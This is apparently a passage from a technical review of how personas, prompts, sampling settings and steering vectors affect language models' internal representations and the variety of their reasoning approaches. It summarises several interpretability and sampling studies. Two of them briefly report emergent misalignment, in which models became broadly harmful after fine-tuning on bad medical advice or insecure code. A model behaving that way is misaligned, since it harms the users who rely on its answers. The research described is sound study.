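Each figure is the correlation between the alignments of the axes and the measured effects of steering. A persona's own alignments predicted the effects best, but those of the opposite persona did fairly well, because many relations, such as that between "kind" and "good", hold under both. Subtracting one persona from the other removes these shared relations, and the differences in alignment still predicted the differences in steering effects at r = .69. The alignments therefore help predict how the model responds to steering, but it hasn't been shown that they cause the persona's political answers, since nobody copied the rearranged activations into a neutral run.

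In the last experiment, Kozlowski and colleagues trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements, such as one giving the genre of a well-known film, with no system prompt. They then applied the same probes under each persona. The probes remained accurate on uncontroversial statements. Their accuracy was 94 to 99 per cent with no system prompt, and the only large drop was from 97 to 88 per cent, for a probe based on sparse autoencoder features under the conservative persona.

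On 360 disputed claims about subjects such as climate change and election integrity, however, the readings depended heavily on the persona. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the standard probe's median probability that a claim was true was 86 per cent with no system prompt, 98 per cent under the liberal persona and well below 50 per cent under the conservative one. Readings from probes for moral acceptability shifted even more clearly. For actions that conservatives tend to approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across probes from 3 to 21 per cent under the liberal persona and from 67 to 97 per cent under the conservative one.

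### Historical personas

A model playing Charles Darwin will readily endorse the luminiferous aether, a substance that physicists once thought carried light. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines whether the model's internal representation of truth changes too. The study tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-8B using 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five general types such as a Victorian spiritualist.

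The main comparison is between statements the persona would have believed, such as the claim about the aether, and statements it would have rejected, such as an invented fact about a similar topic. Both kinds are false today. If the persona changes what the model represents as true, a truth probe should respond differently to the two.

The researchers induced each persona in four ways. A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge. In-context examples gave up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without giving the character's name. Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Character training, a longer process, first trained the model to favor responses that fit a written description of the character's worldview, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

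Another language model judged how well Llama adopted the personas, both on direct questions about identity and on open questions about the character's worldview. The last column of the table contains Sturgeon and colleagues' measure of internal change:

| Method | Identity questions answered in character | Worldview rating (0–100) | Protection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 100% | 59.0 | 0.86 |
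| 32 in-context examples | 50.4% | 30.4 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.4% | 86.8 | 0.93 |

Character training had a protection gap of 0.56. The gap is how much less the probe's scores fell for falsehoods that the persona would have believed than for matched falsehoods that it would have rejected. At one middle layer, for example, system prompts lowered the scores of believed falsehoods by 0.91 and those of rejected falsehoods by 1.88. Adopting a persona lowered the scores for every category of statement, including true ones, perhaps partly because the format of the prompt shifts all the readings. A positive gap therefore doesn't mean that the model came to represent the aether as real.

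The figures from that middle layer also deserve little weight. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain text, and at that depth in Llama it separates true from false in chat format no better than chance. The gaps in the table come from a deeper layer, where the probe works well.

Control prompts show how much of the protection comes from the persona itself. In Qwen3-8B, 32 facts about the right character produced a gap of 1.18. Facts about other characters produced a gap of −0.27 and encyclopaedia text a gap of −0.16, neither distinguishable from zero. In Llama, however, unrelated encyclopaedia text produced a gap more than a third as large as facts about the right character did, although these figures appear to come from the unreliable middle layer.

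For the trained models, Sturgeon and colleagues also placed the probe's scores on a common scale, where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. In Llama, persona fine-tuning raised the score of falsehoods the persona would have believed by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43. These falsehoods presumably scored well above 0 before fine-tuning because old scientific errors sound plausible.

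The researchers compared these models with one that had become broadly harmful after training on bad medical advice, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They also tested how firmly each model held to a false claim. In one test, the model asserted the claim and a user replied that many experts disagreed. In another, the model answered a new question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
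|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The bottom row uses different statements, and its shift is for falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the probe can detect a larger change when one occurs. The fine-tuned models also defended true statements from the persona's era 64.9 per cent of the time, so a general tendency to back down doesn't explain why they retreated on the false ones. They often retracted a claim while staying in character.

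The raw protection gap was larger for fine-tuning than for character training, but with a probe retrained on each model and scores on the common scale, the gap was 0.20 for character training and −0.03 for fine-tuning. Raw gaps are therefore a poor guide to which method changes the model most deeply. Sturgeon and colleagues group prompting and in-context examples with fine-tuning as methods that change what the model says but barely change its representation of truth.

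### Do the two persona studies conflict?

Kozlowski and colleagues found that a one-sentence persona can push a truth probe's output across its midpoint, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that even a detailed persona barely changes the output. The results agree where they overlap. Under the political personas, probes still separated true from false statements about films and places, and under the historical personas, outdated scientific claims still scored closer to false than to true. The disagreement concerns disputed claims, which only Kozlowski and colleagues tested.

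A prompt may shift a model's activations more easily for a disputed claim than for a settled one. The training text contains many confident statements on both sides of an argument about election fraud, but far fewer recent ones in favour of the aether. A standard probe exaggerates this difference because it converts its score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An equal shift in activations can therefore appear decisive for a disputed claim and negligible for a settled one. Lowering a score of 1.8 by 2 points takes the probability from 86 to 45 per cent, while raising a score of −6 by 2 points takes it from 0.2 to 1.8 per cent.

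The two studies also read activations at different positions. Sturgeon and colleagues used the last token of the statement, inside the user's message. Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token of the whole prompt, just before the reply. Activations there help determine the first word of the answer, so a truth probe's output may partly reflect whether the model is about to agree. In Kozlowski and colleagues' experiments with words and axes, averaging over all the tokens after the system prompt roughly halved the differences between personas, although the pattern stayed the same. This is only indirect evidence about the truth probes, because it concerns the axes.

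The two studies are therefore compatible. A persona prompt seems to change how the model represents disputed matters, and what it is about to say, much more than how it represents settled facts. Running both sets of statements through the same model and reading both positions would test this explanation, but neither study did this.

The choice between algebra and geometry is more like a disputed claim than a settled fact, because both approaches are correct and both are common in the training text. A prompt may therefore influence the choice of approach more than the stability of truth probes suggests. This is only an analogy, though, and truth probes can't test it.

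### Which parts of the model carry the effect

Activation patching can trace how a changed word in the prompt leads to a changed answer. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) used system prompts that differed by a single token, such as "good student" and "bad student". It tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Changing the token had a tiny overall effect. In the smallest model, negative descriptions lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.27 percentage points relative to positive ones.

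For each pair of personas, Poonia and Jain selected the questions that the model answered correctly with one and wrongly with the other. They then copied activations from the correct run into the wrong run, one component at a time. In the smallest model, the components that most improved the answer were the feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 3 and the attention parts of layers 9 to 11. Copying the output of the first feed-forward part only at the changed word worked nearly as well as copying it at every position. The early feed-forward parts affected the output only through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that early layers build a richer representation of the persona word, which attention in the middle layers then uses to influence the answer.

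The changed word's position was almost certain to matter, because the two prompts are identical everywhere else and any difference has to start there. The role of the middle attention layers is more informative. The experiment used only questions where changing one word flipped the answer, so the two answers were probably almost equally likely for most of them. It shows where a small effect travels in the model, but the effect of an instruction that changes the whole course of a solution might travel differently.

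Prompts can also specify the same task in different ways. A user can write "Map a country to its capital city", or can list Japan and Tokyo, Chile and Santiago, and leave the model to infer the pattern. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether instructions and examples act through the same attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. They used a tool called a function vector, which they built as follows:

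1. Run the model on many prompts for a task and average the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Give the model an uninformative prompt, such as a list in which the capitals are shuffled. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head, keep the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks, and add up their average outputs. The sum is the function vector for the task.

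Adding a function vector to the residual stream can make the model perform a task even when the prompt doesn't specify it. The uninformative prompts used for instructions were random text of similar probability, Wikipedia passages or instructions for other tasks. In the best models, function vectors from instructions raised accuracy from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent on prompts with neither instructions nor examples.

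The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples had only 7 heads in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average, so the overlap is small but well above chance. The top heads for instructions hardly changed when Davidson and colleagues used longer instructions or different uninformative prompts, so the low overlap is less likely to be noise in the ranking.

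Most models did better with both function vectors than with either alone, as one would expect if the two carry different information. But in some cases, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention. Heads selected using instructions were fairly useful for building a vector from examples, while heads selected using examples were less useful for building one from instructions.

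The experiments covered about 50 simple tasks with short answers, and Davidson and colleagues note that another method might still find a shared representation. *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) used a different method and reached a similar conclusion, that prompting techniques with similar performance work through distinct internal mechanisms. A difference between prompts can therefore be causally important inside the model without changing the approach it takes. For example, the instruction "use geometry" and a worked geometric example might act through different attention heads and lead to the same solution with the right triangle.

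The effect of a set of prompts also depends on how the model was trained. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave 1,000 persona prompts to Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and used the participation ratio to estimate how many directions carried the variation in its last-token activations. The ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. It is 2 when two directions carry equal variance, and 1.2 when one carries 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent. Fine-tuning the model on insecure computer code lowered the ratio in the final layer by 10.5 per cent, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the drop in a control model fine-tuned on secure code.

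The same prompts spread the activations over fewer directions after one kind of training than after another. Costa and Vicente trained each version of the model only once, so some of the difference could be chance. The effect was also small and uneven in most earlier layers.

### Following an effect through a whole solution

Nearly all of this evidence comes from activations in the prompt and from answers of a word or two, but a solution to a mathematics problem is much longer. A prompt's effect on the activations at the colon after "Solution:" might fade within a sentence, or it might determine the first step and persist because the rest of the solution builds on that step.

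*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) comes closest to studying approaches in this way. It trains a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the written solution will derive the answer or find it by enumeration (checking cases one after another). If the model nearly always enumerates when a problem involves a certain function, the probe can score well just by recognising the function. To control for this, the paper also trains probes on labels shuffled among solutions that involve the same function and come from the same test set. A probe that recognises only the function or the test set does equally well with real and shuffled labels, so only a better score with real labels is evidence that the activations contain information about the approach. The experiment doesn't vary the prompt, and a probe alone can't show that the model uses the information.

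*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides causal evidence that the activations in a chain of thought contain something that helps to solve the problem. The method copies activations from a written chain of thought into a run whose prompt asks for the answer directly. It then sorts the activations by the result of this patching and contrasts them to find a separate direction for each question. Rotating a single activation towards that direction makes the model reason under the direct prompt, with far fewer tokens than a full chain of thought. However, the experiment tests how the model gets to an answer at all, not which of several valid approaches it takes.

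No published experiment appears to test directly how a prompt acts inside the model to change its approach. Such a test would vary only the prompt, track the activations as the model writes its solution, intervene on them, and have a judge decide whether the approach changed.

A probe for the model's approach is most informative at the start of a solution, before the text shows which approach the model is taking. Once a solution contains the words "draw the right triangle", its activations will reflect geometry whatever the prompt was, and the probe may only be detecting what the model has already written. In the solutions that *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* examines, the model begins by restating the question, which gives researchers some text to probe before the approach appears. A researcher could also supply the same neutral opening in every run, such as "Let d be the distance from the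 origin to the line", so that any difference in the activations on those words must come from the prompt.

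## Getting different approaches by prompting and sampling

Any user can change a model's prompt, and most software also lets users change the temperature. Steering and training require access to the model's activations or weights, so they are worth the trouble only if they work better than these simpler methods.

### Three kinds of prompt change

The distance problem shows what a change of prompt might be expected to vary:

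| Change | Example | What it should mainly vary |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "How far is the line 3x + 4y = 25 from the origin?" | Wording and layout |
| Persona or style | "You are a patient schoolteacher" | Exposition, length and level of detail |
| Named method | "Use the right triangle that the line forms with the axes" | The approach |

The boundaries between these kinds of prompt aren't strict. Rewording a problem could change the approach if the model was equally likely to use algebra or geometry, and a model playing a land surveyor might favour geometry. But only a prompt that names a method specifies which approach to take.

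Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of rewordings and personas on a creative task, rather than on reasoning, in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, running each of 10 prompts 100 times per model. Four prompts made minor changes, such as new phrasing or typing errors. Others made larger ones, such as adding the persona of the most creative person on the planet. An automatic scorer rated each idea's originality from 1 to 5.

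| Source of variation | Share for originality | Share for number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs of the same pairing | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The persona raised originality, as did a prompt that suggested areas to think about and one that listed ideas to avoid. The minor changes made little difference to originality, though one of them, a ban on titles and colons, reduced the share of unique ideas by 5.9 percentage points because the models repeated the same phrasings. The persona's effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the twelve with the persona but as low as eleventh with other prompts.

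We can infer little from these figures about approaches to a mathematics problem. Originality here is the average rating of the ideas in a response, so a prompt could raise it while producing the same list every time. Responses contained about 48 ideas on average, and averaging over so many hides much of the variation between runs. Unlike the steps of a mathematical solution, uses for a bottle also don't have to fit together into a correct argument. Haase and colleagues warn that the shares may differ for mathematics and coding.

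The effect of a persona also depends on how the prompt conveys it. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that interview-style prompts and names such as "Ms. Hernandez" helped reduce stereotyping in five open models. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media profiles and answered survey questions, tasks that again involve no reasoning.

### Listing methods before solving

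A user who doesn't know which methods to name can ask the model. Handa, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedSampling*, do this as follows:

1. The model names one concept, usually a theorem, that could help to solve the problem.
2. Given the problem and the list so far, it names another. This step repeats until the list has K concepts or the model has no more to offer.
3. For each concept, the model writes M solutions, with only that concept added to the prompt.

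One problem used to test GuidedSampling is to find the maximum of (x − y)/(x⁴ + y⁴ + 6). Of 1,000 ordinary samples, 892 used the AM-GM inequality (the average of non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean), and these consistently reached a wrong answer. With GuidedSampling, only 77 of 1,000 used it. The inequality can solve the problem, though. Applied to x⁴, 1, 1 and 1, it gives x⁴ + 3 ≥ 4x, and similarly y⁴ + 3 ≥ −4y. Adding the two shows that the denominator is at least four times the numerator, so the maximum is 1/4, reached at x = 1, y = −1. In most ordinary samples, then, the model chose a sound approach but couldn't carry it out.

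Across three models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, GuidedSampling raised pass@50 by an average of 21.8 per cent on MATH, 11.9 per cent on graduate-level science questions, 11.3 per cent on the programming test HumanEval and 3.1 per cent on olympiad problems. These gains are somewhat overstated because Handa and colleagues chose the value of K that scored best on each test. Majority voting improved less, from 32.8 to 35.9 per cent on average.

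On MATH, the average number of distinct concepts per problem rose only from 3.54 to 3.66, so the increase can't explain much of the gain. GuidedSampling may spread attempts more evenly over the same concepts, as it did with the inequality. Naming a theorem may also improve each attempt by acting as a hint.

Handa and colleagues derive a condition under which such hints help. Suppose a relevant concept multiplies the chance of a correct solution by at least k, and the model generates a relevant concept with probability P. GuidedSampling then beats ordinary sampling whenever k × P is greater than 1. For example, if a relevant concept doubles the chance of success, the model needs to generate a relevant concept more than half the time.

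Some models can't produce a useful list of concepts. Qwen2.5-3B named only 1.13 distinct concepts per HumanEval problem and did worse than with ordinary sampling. When it used concepts from Llama-3.2-3B instead, its pass@50 rose to 83.5 per cent, 3.65 points above ordinary sampling. The method also lowered Qwen's pass@50 by 3.3 per cent on commonsense questions, where there are few well-defined concepts to name.

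### Asking for several answers at once

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) prompt a language model for several responses together with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee. They trace the lack of variety to the human ratings used in training, because raters tend to prefer familiar text even when two responses are equally correct. In their mathematical model, training on such ratings raises the probability of each equally good response to a power γ greater than 1 and then rescales. With γ = 3, two jokes with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent end up at 77 and 23. A request for one joke therefore tends to produce the most typical joke, while a request for five tends to produce the most typical set of five, which contains different jokes.

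The procedure is short:

1. Ask for five responses with their probabilities.
2. Repeat the request until there are enough. In the creative-writing experiments, six requests gave 30 responses.
3. Keep them all or, if the task needs only one, draw one at random or according to the stated probabilities.

A user can also ask only for responses with a probability below, say, 1 per cent, which increases variety further.

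The table shows diversity scores based on embedding distance, averaged across models:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A plain list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

The full method gives 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of single requests, but the plain list already provides 59 to 89 per cent of the improvement. Human raters found the full method's poems, stories and jokes more varied than those from a plain list. Asking for probabilities doesn't always help, though. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o was allowed up to 100 answers to simple questions with many possible answers. It covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers with a plain request for all of them and 77.6 per cent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

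The mathematics experiments in *Verbalized Sampling* use the method to generate training data, such as new competition problems. They don't test whether the method produces different approaches to the same problem.

*Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin, Saparina and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of getting several solutions to the same problem. Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters solved grade-school math problems from the GSM8K test either in separate runs, by writing all the solutions in a single response, or by writing them one at a time with the earlier solutions in the prompt.

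When Qwen3-8B wrote solutions in separate runs, 35 per cent of the arithmetic steps were distinct. This rose to 64 per cent when it wrote them in a single response and 80 per cent when it wrote them one at a time, while accuracy stayed at 90 to 91 per cent. But Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 94 to 73 per cent when it wrote solutions one at a time, and the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 89 to 73 per cent when it wrote them in a single response.

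The measure favours small sets, because five copies of one solution score 20 per cent while two copies score 50. Single responses contained only two to four solutions on average, so part of their apparent variety comes from having fewer solutions. Writing solutions one at a time produced about as many as separate runs did, so the increase in variety from that method is more convincing. But hardly any grade-school problems passed the earlier filter, which selected problems with several workable approaches, so most of the new variety probably lies in how the models arrange the arithmetic.

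Larger models can lose accuracy too. When Yang and colleagues asked for multiple strategies instead of one solution, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69 of 80 competition problems instead of 76, even though one correct strategy was enough to count a problem as solved. Four of the lost problems were in geometry. The other three models' scores changed by at most two problems. To avoid putting several full solutions in one response, a user can first ask for short plans and then have the model solve each in a separate run.

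### Raising the temperature

Temperature is the easiest setting to change, but it only weakly affects which approach a model takes. In the MATH500 experiments by Khanh and colleagues described earlier, raising it from 0.2 to 1 added only about half a solution to the judge's count.

Moderate temperatures do little harm to accuracy. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, found that Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on five tests barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 1.2. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49 correct answers out of 156 at a temperature of 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1. Those differences are too small to show whether temperature helped or hurt.

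At higher temperatures, unlikely tokens begin to derail calculations. Many sampling rules limit the damage by excluding the least likely tokens before each draw. *p-less Sampling* (2025) compares several such rules and reports that greater diversity at high temperatures comes with lower accuracy, though how much lower depends on the rule.

Wu and colleagues mixed temperatures, making 1,024 attempts per problem at each of twelve temperatures, plus one attempt at zero. Across four models and five tests, the pooled attempts solved 7.3 percentage points more problems than 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.6. The pool contains twelve times as many attempts, which could explain some of the gain. For Qwen3-4B on one competition, however, they found that 13,312 attempts at a single temperature solved no more problems than 1,024, after discarding lucky guesses.

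They conclude that sampling at different temperatures solves different hard problems, but their main example is weak. On one problem, 2 of 1,024 attempts succeeded at a temperature of 0.7 and none at 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a batch of 1,024 would still contain no successes about 14 per cent of the time. They also describe the problem as having essentially one correct line of reasoning, so it can't show that temperature produces a variety of approaches. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) gives each question its own "temperature profile", a curve of performance against temperature, which could be used to test their conclusion more carefully.

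Increasing the measured diversity of solutions may not improve results. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) generates ten solutions to each GSM8K problem, using a method designed to spread their embeddings apart. The solutions were more diverse than those from ordinary sampling, but pass@10 didn't improve. Ordinary sampling already reached 92.5 per cent at its best temperature, 1.2. When solutions were selected for diversity alone, only about half were correct.

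### Mixing approaches in sets of equal size

Most of these methods change the quality of each attempt as well as the variety, so we can't tell from their results how much variety itself contributes. The controlled test by Lee and colleagues separates the two by comparing sets of equal size whose solutions follow one, two or four plans. GPT-5.2 wrote the plans, each with a core idea and three to eight steps but no final answer, and the test used only those that passed the filter described earlier. The sets contain 4, 8 or 16 solutions, split equally among the plans. For best-of-N, a separate model scores each step, and a solution's rating is its lowest step score.

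If plans are chosen at random, the average solution is equally good whether a set of solutions uses one plan or several. Suppose one plan succeeds 80 per cent of the time and another never does. Two attempts with the good plan produce at least one correct solution 96 per cent of the time, and two with the bad plan never do, so picking one plan at random and using it twice succeeds 48 per cent of the time. Trying each plan once succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Using different plans therefore protects against spending every attempt on one that doesn't work.

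The percentages of problems solved by majority voting were:

| Model | 4 solutions: 1, 2 and 4 approaches | 16 solutions: 1, 2 and 4 approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 51.0, 54.1, 56.6 | 58.1, 62.9, 64.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.4, 40.6, 45.6 | 45.0, 51.4, 57.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7, 64.1, 66.0 | 65.2, 69.6, 71.6 |

For Llama and GPT-4o-mini, four solutions that used four different approaches did slightly better than sixteen that all used one. In sets of 16, going from one approach to two produced at least half of the total gain. Best-of-N and pass@k also improved, and the gain from one approach to four was statistically significant for every model, method and set size.

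GPT-4o-mini's gain from its own plans was also smaller on measures other than voting. With 16 solutions, going from one approach to four raised pass@16 from 84.6 to 86.7 per cent and best-of-N from 74.6 to 75.8, though the best-of-N gain was not statistically significant. With a single approach, its own plans did better than GPT-5.2's, perhaps because it chose methods it could carry out well.

The comparison doesn't include solutions written without a plan, where the model could use its default approach. That approach may work better than a randomly chosen plan, so the gain over ordinary sampling could be smaller than it appears in the table.

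Variety also helps only if the model can carry out the alternatives. Lee and colleagues examined this in a separate experiment, fine-tuning one version of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions with different approaches and another to write the same approach in three formats. When asked for a single solution, the two versions were about equally accurate (69.0 and 68.3 per cent).

On problems where Qwen3-4B could carry out several approaches, the version trained on different approaches was 11.7 percentage points more accurate. On 30 problems where a stronger model could carry out several approaches but Qwen3-4B couldn't, the advantage was 3.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.4 to 7.5. This experiment changed the model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence that prompting has the same limit.

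Having three separate chances may not explain the whole gain, either. On olympiad problems, the version trained on different approaches got 67.6 per cent of its solutions correct, and at least one of the three was correct on 69.8 per cent of problems. The three solutions to a problem were therefore nearly always all correct or all wrong. The model wrote them in one response, so the later ones may have followed the first answer.

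### A fair baseline for steering

Putting a plan in the prompt specifies the approach directly and works even with models whose activations are inaccessible. A steering method could beat temperature sampling and still do worse than such a prompt, so it should be compared with both. In a fair comparison, the model would write its own plans, because plans from GPT-5.2 bring in knowledge that a smaller model may lack. Both methods would get the same total number of tokens, including those used for planning, and the same judge would count the different approaches in an equal number of correct solutions from each method. The comparison would also need to report accuracy, because a method can increase variety by making the model worse at solving the problem.

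## Steering a model towards a chosen reasoning behaviour

A steering vector changes a model's activations without adding text to the prompt. Most of the vectors described here target general habits of reasoning, such as going back to correct a mistake, rather than particular approaches, such as algebra or geometry.

### Building a steering vector

The standard procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as backtracking, in which the model abandons what it was trying and returns to an earlier point.
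2. Collect some text that shows the behaviour and some that doesn't.
3. Run the model on both and record its activations at a chosen layer and token position.
4. Average the activations for each kind of text and subtract one average from the other.
5. Multiply the result by a number that sets its strength.
6. Add it to the activations at that layer while the model generates.

In symbols, where h is an activation during generation and α is the strength:

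v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

h′ = h + αv

Suppose activations contained only two numbers. Two texts with backtracking have activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), which average (5, 6). Two texts without it have activations (1, 3) and (3, 1), which average (2, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the averages, (3, 4). If the model's activation during a new solution is (2, 1), adding the steering vector multiplied by α = 1 moves it to (5, 5), close to the backtracking average. With α = 4 it moves to (14, 17), far from any of the examples, and the later layers may not process it sensibly.

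Some researchers subtract the average of the whole collection instead of collecting texts without the behaviour. In the example, that average is (3.5, 4) and the vector becomes (1.5, 2), which has the same direction and half the length. Reinforcement learning can also produce a steering vector, without contrasting texts.

### What each choice affects

The choice of text matters because subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two sets. If the texts with backtracking are also chattier, the vector will make the model chattier. In *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, Zhang and Viteri (2024) limited such differences by using the same 300 or so questions in both sets. They added an instruction to think step by step in one set and to answer immediately in the other.

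The position at which activations are read can matter just as much. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the text and the position from which they took the activations. They steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards mentioning things such as coffee, writing in a certain style (for example, with many emojis), refusing requests or talking nonsense. An output counted as a success if a judge found the target behaviour and the text was still readable.

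| Source of the activations | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question, without an answer | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best source for an emoji vector was the activations at the last token before the answer, where the model has processed the instruction and is about to follow it. Answers full of emojis were a poor source. Ye and colleagues checked this with tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the behaviour ends as soon as the answer appears. Activations from just before the answer again steered the model much better than an average that included the answer.

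Those activations also contain irrelevant information, such as the topic of the question. To remove it, Ye and colleagues subtracted the activation produced by the same question and answer opening without the instruction or examples that specified the behaviour. Subtracting this instead of ordinary contrasting examples raised the success of averaged vectors from 60 to 86 per cent in Gemma-2-9B, from 35 to 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 58 to 73 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. These are the best scores over many layers and steering strengths, so a user with a single setting should expect lower ones.

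None of these tasks involves a long solution. But if the finding carries over, a vector for geometry should come from activations at the colon after "Solution:", with and without "use geometry" in the prompt, rather than from finished geometric solutions.

A position that carries clear information about a property may not yield a useful vector. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, trained a very small model (3 million parameters) on an arithmetic puzzle in which it marks each time it backtracks. Near the end of an attempt, probes separated successful from unsuccessful attempts with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet none of the probes' directions consistently improved the model's reasoning when added to its activations. Vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely did no better.

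Researchers usually steer at a layer in the middle of the model or later. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that steering Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, worked poorly in the early layers but worked well after layer 20.

The right strength depends on how often the vector is added. For Llama-3-8B, Zhang and Viteri used a strength of 20 when adding their vector once, while the model processed the prompt, and a strength of 1 when adding it at every generated token. Both methods averaged 71.5 per cent across four tests, while prompting the model to think step by step averaged 69.8 per cent.

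### Backtracking, uncertainty and testing examples

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which are smaller open models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. They targeted behaviours that these models show more often than ordinary models do, including backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing an idea on an example.

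The models reasoned through 500 tasks in ten categories, and GPT-4o labelled the passages that showed each behaviour. For each behaviour, Venhoff and colleagues averaged the activations over the labelled passages and the token just before each one, where the model is about to begin the behaviour. They subtracted the average over the whole dataset from each result, then scaled the resulting vectors to the length of the average activation to compare the behaviours at equal strength.

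To choose a layer without generating new solutions for every option, they estimated how much adding the vector would change the model's next-token predictions:

change in predictions ≈ v · g

Here g is the gradient, the rate at which the predictions change with each number in the activation. If g is (0.2, 0.1), the vector (3, 4) changes the measure by about 3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 1. They chose the layer with the largest average effect, ignoring early layers where the vectors mostly encoded particular words. This was layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 29 for most behaviours in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. A large change in predictions may not be the intended one, so they still had to test the vectors on whole solutions.

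On 50 new tasks, adding a behaviour's vector increased the share of the text that showed that behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct. Backtracking is the behaviour closest to a change of approach, because Venhoff and colleagues define it as abandoning the current approach and exploring an alternative.

Increasing a behaviour doesn't always help. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that the behaviours most amplified in reasoning models are not those that best predict a correct answer. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered from detected errors two to three times as often as ordinary models. But on the logic test LogiQA2, ordinary models recovered more often and also scored higher.

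### Blending several directions

A single averaged vector gives every problem the same push, although one problem might benefit from careful arithmetic and another from rearranging an equation. Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, adapt the vector to the problem:

1. For each training question, subtract the last-token activation under a neutral prompt from the one under a prompt to think step by step.
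2. Sort these differences into clusters and take the centre of each, called a prototype.
3. For a new question, project the model's activation h onto every prototype μⱼ and add up the projections: v(h) = Σ (h · μⱼ / |μⱼ|²) μⱼ.
4. Add this vector, multiplied by a strength, at the first generated token only.

A prototype gets more weight when the activation already points in its direction. With Llama-3-8B on the grade-school test GSM8K, accuracy was:

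| Prompt | No steering | One averaged vector | Blended prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 71% | 75% | 78% |
| Neutral | 68% | 74% | 78% |
| Avoid step-by-step reasoning | 11% | 18% | 21% |

On AQuA-RAT, a test of algebra word problems, the gains over a single vector were one to three points.

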